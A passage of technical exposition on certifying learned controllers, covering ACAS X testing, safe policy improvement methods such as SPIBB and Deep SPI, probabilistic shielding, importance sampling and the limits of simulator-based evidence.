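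Most of the evidence for ACAS X came from simulation, which the team checked with flight tests. They flew 279 scripted encounters, keeping the aircraft far enough apart to be safe, and used the results to correct their models and the system itself. Airline pilots then flew with the system for nine months in ordinary traffic, which showed that the traffic alerts and the tracking software needed changes. Neither set of flights was large enough to measure the collision rate.

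Committees of regulators, manufacturers, aircraft operators, and pilots' and air traffic controllers' unions discussed the results and evaluations by outside groups. They then agreed on a published standard that includes the logic as program code. Aviation authorities approve each manufacturer's equipment and its installation in aircraft. After deployment, every advisory triggers an automatic radio report, and analysts collect these reports to find problems that the tests missed.

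Designers spent 15 months alternating between simulated evaluations and changes to the ACAS X logic. Repeated tuning against one set of encounters inflates later results on that set, which is a good reason for outside evaluation. Katz and colleagues consider the step from written rules to an optimised table significant for regulators, and they expect neural networks to require new certification processes.

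### Improving on a baseline using its own records

Testing a new controller can itself be dangerous. Safe policy improvement avoids this by learning from records of the baseline in operation, and gives a guarantee before the new controller has made a single decision. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards multiplied by increasing powers of a discount factor γ < 1, and its value V is the expected return. The guarantee is

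Pr(V_new ≥ V_baseline − ζ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where ζ is an allowed loss and δ a small probability of error. In form this is a non-inferiority claim with margin ζ.

The best-known method is safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB). In each state, any action that occurs fewer than N times in the records keeps its baseline probability. Among the other actions, the one with the highest estimated value gets all the remaining probability. Suppose that in one state the baseline braked 600 times, kept its speed 350 times and accelerated 50 times, and N is 200. The new policy still accelerates 5% of the time, and the other 95% goes to either braking or keeping speed, whichever has the higher estimated value.

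This caution limits SPIBB's use for braking. An action that the baseline never takes does not appear in the data, so its probability stays at zero. If the recorded car never brakes harder than 6 m/s², SPIBB cannot produce a policy that brakes at 8 m/s². If the baseline always takes the same action in a given state, the new policy is a copy of it.

The data requirement is severe. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, give an upper bound on the necessary N, which reads as follows once ζ is squared, as the units require:

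N ≤ 32·V_max² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) · ln(8|S|²|A|²/δ).

Here V_max is the largest possible value, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For a small problem with 100 states, 4 actions, V_max = 1, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.05 and an allowed loss of 0.1, the formula gives about 22 million occurrences of each action in each state.

In practice, researchers choose a much smaller N and calculate the loss that it allows. With N = 200, the formula allows a loss of 33 in this example, and a tighter formula allows just under 30. But values lie between −1 and 1, so no policy can lose more than 2, and the guarantee rules out no possible loss until N reaches about 55,000 occurrences.

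### Recent work on the data requirement

Engelen and colleagues reduce the data requirement by using known structure. If several situations share a probability, such as the chance of slipping on any icy square of a grid, their method pools the observations from all of them. It also needs no data to discard an action whose best possible result is worse than another action's worst possible result. Each technique improved data efficiency by up to about two orders of magnitude on some of their five test problems, and combining them worked best on one problem.

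A drawback of pooling is that one wrong estimate affects many states. In 1,024 repetitions per problem, some of the resulting policies did worse than the baseline. Engelen and colleagues point out that all the losses stayed within the allowed ζ, but ζ was about 2,895 in their taxi problem, so staying within it shows little. In a rock-paper-scissors game, raising N from 200 to 1,000 reduced the allowed loss from 41 to 19 and made the bad runs less severe.

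Counting doesn't work for neural networks, because a car is almost never in exactly the same state twice. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) replaces the counts with a learned model of the environment. The paper includes a proof that the true improvement is at least the improvement predicted by the model minus an error term, which depends on how well the model predicts rewards and next states in the states the old policy visits. The proof requires the new policy to stay close to the old one, so no action's probability may grow by a factor of 1/γ or more in one update (an increase of about 1% for γ = 0.99).

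The practical algorithm discourages larger changes but doesn't forbid them, so a trained network may violate the theorem's condition. On 57 Atari games, it matched or exceeded two strong learning methods, but these results only concern game scores. The error term also applies again at every update, so many small permitted losses can add up.

### A guarantee about reward

Even a tight guarantee of this kind concerns expected return, so it covers safety only to the extent that the reward does. For example, a driving policy might gain one point for every second it saves and lose 100,000 points for a crash. The baseline crashes on one trip in 10,000. A new policy crashes on two in 10,000 but is 30 seconds faster. The extra crashes lower its average return by 10 points per trip and the time saved raises it by 30, so the new policy counts as an improvement although it crashes twice as often. The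 crash penalty would have to exceed 300,000 points for the new policy to score below the baseline.

Discounting weakens the penalty further. With γ = 0.95 and ten decisions a second, a crash ten seconds ahead carries 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, of its penalty. If the only reward is minus the collision speed and there is no discounting, the guarantee becomes a comparison of average collision speeds with margin ζ.

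Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, make the same objection to SPIBB, because it guarantees only approximate improvement on a baseline that it assumes to be safe. They add a separate safety requirement. They use the records to compute an interval for the probability of each possible next state. From these intervals, they find each action's worst-case probability of entering an unsafe state or never reaching the goal, assuming the best choices are made afterwards. A shield blocks every action whose risk is above a threshold, in both the new policy and the baseline.

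The intervals are wide when data are scarce. In a problem with 400 possible transitions and an overall confidence of 90%, ten observations of an action determine each probability only to within 0.67, while 10,000 observations determine it to within 0.02. The user must also know which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. If no action meets the threshold in some state, the software allows the actions that come closest, and the theorem no longer applies.

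On four benchmarks with 1,000 runs each, the shield helped most when there was little data. On the largest, a version of Pac-Man with 118,000 states, the worst 1% of runs with the shield scored better than the average run without it. The threshold applies to each decision separately and doesn't account for risks already taken, so the total risk over a run can exceed it.

### Other scenarios, rare hazards and wrong simulators

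Every percentage from a test depends on how the tester chose the scenarios. ACAS X had 17% fewer near collisions than TCAS in one set of encounters and 54% fewer in another. In airspace where aircraft often climb fast and turn at the same time, the reduction could be less than 17%. If the tester can show that no kind of scenario is more than r times as common in service as in the test, the crash rate in service is at most r times the rate in the test. With r = 10, the 0.3% bound from 1,000 crash-free runs becomes 3%.

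The tests should also begin well before the emergency, so that they include how fast each controller was driving, and how close to parked cars, when the obstacle appeared.

A hazard that occurs on one trip in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not occurring in 1,000 random trips. Importance sampling reduces this problem by making dangerous scenarios more common in the test and then correcting for the change in frequency. Suppose the car in front brakes hard on one trip in 1,000, and the tester raises this to one in two. Each crash in a run with hard braking counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a crash. If the learned controller crashes 50 times in 10,000 runs, always after hard braking, its estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.002/10,000, or one trip in 100,000. Katz and colleagues note that it can be hard to choose which scenarios to favour, although adaptive methods help. Weighting cannot correct for a hazard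 that the scenario model leaves out.

Errors in the simulator affect both controllers, and some of them cancel in a paired test. Errors that the learned controller adapted to during training don't cancel. Suppose the learned controller is really 0.1 m/s worse than the baseline, but the simulator makes it look 0.3 m/s better than it is. More runs then narrow the confidence interval around a false advantage of 0.2 m/s.

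The simulator used in the aircraft search assumed noiseless sensors and pilots who always obeyed after a fixed delay, so no number of simulated encounters could have revealed a collision in which a crew disobeyed the system's advice. This happened over Überlingen in 2002, when two aircraft equipped with TCAS collided after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that contradicted the system's advice.
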